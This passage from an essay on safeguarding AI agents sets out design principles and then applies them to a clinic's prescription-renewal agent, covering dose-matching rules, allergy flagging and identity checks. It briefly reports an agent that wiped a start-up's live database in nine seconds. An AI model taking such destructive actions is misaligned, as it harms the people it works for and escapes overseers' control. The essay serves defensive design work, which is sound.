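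An agent needs a limit on the total effect of its actions as well as on each action. The hospital's privacy budget limits the total privacy loss from its counts, and a total spending limit covers all the owner's tickets together.

A fallible model should propose, and something more reliable should decide whether to accept the proposal. For a coding agent, a proof checker can make that decision. Where no reliable checker exists, as with detecting scams, a classifier should be able to add a warning or a delay but not to grant permission.

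The means of recovery should be out of the agent's reach, because a person may not be able to intervene in time. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions an agent that wiped a start-up's live database in nine seconds. Someone watching the screen could hardly have stopped it, but a backup under a separate password would survive.

People's attention should be saved for decisions they can judge. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a plainly dangerous command, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". The system's designers should decide when the agent must ask for approval, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may not ask when it should. For the most sensitive decisions, Jenkins and colleagues suggest requiring users to prove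 their identity instead of clicking "yes".

Developers should publish what a protection does not cover, and check it again when the system changes. seL4's developers, for example, list the assumptions behind their proof. A published failure rate should likewise include the date, version and conditions of the test.

### A clinic's repeat prescriptions

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a week from patients asking to renew a prescription. It wants an agent to read each message, renew the prescription if that is safe, and reply. The agent would read untrusted text, see medical records and renew prescriptions, so it would have all three of Meta's properties, and the Five Eyes agencies would probably advise against using it. But the parts of the job don't all need the same protection.

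Following Doshi and colleagues' method, the clinic starts with what patients could lose. They could receive a harmful dose or a medicine they are allergic to, someone else could get their medicine, a message could reveal their illness, or they could run out of medicine. A patient with type 1 diabetes can die without insulin, so the clinic can't assume that refusing a request is safe. It therefore needs a rule that every request the system doesn't renew reaches a pharmacist the same day. Ordinary code can enforce this rule and alert a second person if nobody has dealt with the request by a set time.

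For doses, the clinic could require the medicine, strength, dose and timing to exactly match a prescription that a doctor has signed and that is not yet due for review. The patient must also be due for more. The agent then only works out which of the patient's current prescriptions the message refers to, so a message claiming that the doctor has doubled the dose has no effect. This rule is better than a table of the largest safe daily amount of each medicine, which would miss some dangerous errors. For example, people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them.

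Testing couldn't replace this rule, because showing that fewer than one renewal in a million has the wrong dose would take nearly 60 years of the clinic's requests without an error. The rule is short and one program can enforce it, so it is a good candidate for a proof. The proof could also cover the case where two requests arrive together, showing that they can't produce two supplies. It would assume that the signed prescription is right. If a doctor typed "daily" instead of "weekly", the program would repeat the mistake. The program also couldn't detect that a patient's kidneys had got worse, which is one reason for the review date. The clinic shouldn't leave changes of dose to the agent, though the agent can collect the information the doctor needs.

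Allergy checks are partly exact. Code can compare a medicine's ingredients with the allergies in the patient's record, but the record may be incomplete. A patient might write, "Same again please, though the last lot brought me out in a rash." Only a person or a model can recognise this as a possible allergy.

Suppose two messages a week mention a new reaction, and a model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 12 messages a week, which a pharmacist can check in an hour at five minutes each. The model will miss about ten reactions a year. That is a clear improvement if nobody read the messages before. But if a pharmacist used to read every message and missed only five a year, replacing her with the model would double the misses.

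The clinic can depend less on the model by adding a question about new reactions to the request form and having code send every "yes" to the pharmacist. The model should be able to put a prescription on hold but never to remove an allergy from the record. If a patient writes that she is no longer allergic to penicillin, a doctor should decide whether to remove the allergy.

A secure login shows that someone has the patient's phone or password, but that person could be a relative. The clinic can limit the harm by sending medicines only to the pharmacy already on the patient's record, and by requiring a separate identity check before anyone changes that pharmacy. An impostor could then get no more than one supply before the next was due. This limit covers only one clinic, so a person registered at two could still collect twice. For opioids, even one supply may be too much, and people who want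 them have good reason to keep trying, so a doctor should approve each request.

The last part is replying to patients. Code should build each reply from a fixed template and send it only to the contact details on record. The template should leave out the name of the medicine, since someone else may see the patient's screen, and the dosing instructions should come word for word from the signed prescription. If a patient asks whether she can also take ibuprofen, the agent should pass the question to the pharmacist, because a wrong answer could harm her before anyone corrected it.

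A model can also move urgent messages, such as "my lips are swelling", to the top of the queue. It will miss some, so before the patient starts writing, the form should explain how to get emergency help, and every automatic reply should repeat those instructions. These replies should never suggest that someone has read the message and found nothing wrong.
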